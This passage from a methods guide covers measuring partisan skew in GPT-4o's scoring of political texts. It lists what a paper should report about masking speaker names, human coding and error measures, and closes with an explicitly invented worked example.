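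The evidence that Fox News leans right and MSNBC leans left is strong. MSNBC's average fell from 46.1 to 34.3 after the 2016 election, which would not have happened if GPT-4o were scoring the network on a fixed reputation. The claim that Fox News is further from neutral is less certain, because it depends on whether GPT-4o puts the middle of the scale in the right place.

### What a paper should report

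Baumann and colleagues ask researchers to disclose every model, prompt and setting they tried, and to choose their methods before the analysis. A paper that claims to have reduced partisan skew should also include:

- the full prompt, everything the script sent with each text, and the masking rules
- the number of texts masked, changed and discarded for each party
- how the researchers chose the human-coded texts, what the coders knew about the speakers, and how well they agreed on each party's texts
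- the mean error, the average size of error and the correlation with human scores for each party, in every version tested
- the skew in each version and the change between versions, with intervals
- how often the model recognised the speaker or party in masked texts, separately for each party
- the gap between the parties before and after correction
- the human and model scores, and the code, where the law and the data licence allow it.

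For the invented example, the main results would fit in a short paragraph:

Coders who did not know who the speakers were scored a random sample of 100 speeches from each party. Masking reduced the skew from 0.20 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.30) to 0.05 (−0.05 to 0.15), a fall of 0.15 (0.09 to 0.21). The average absolute error was 0.31 with names and 0.29 without. With masking, Party A scored 0.25 higher than Party B before correction and 0.20 higher (0.10 to 0.30) after it.
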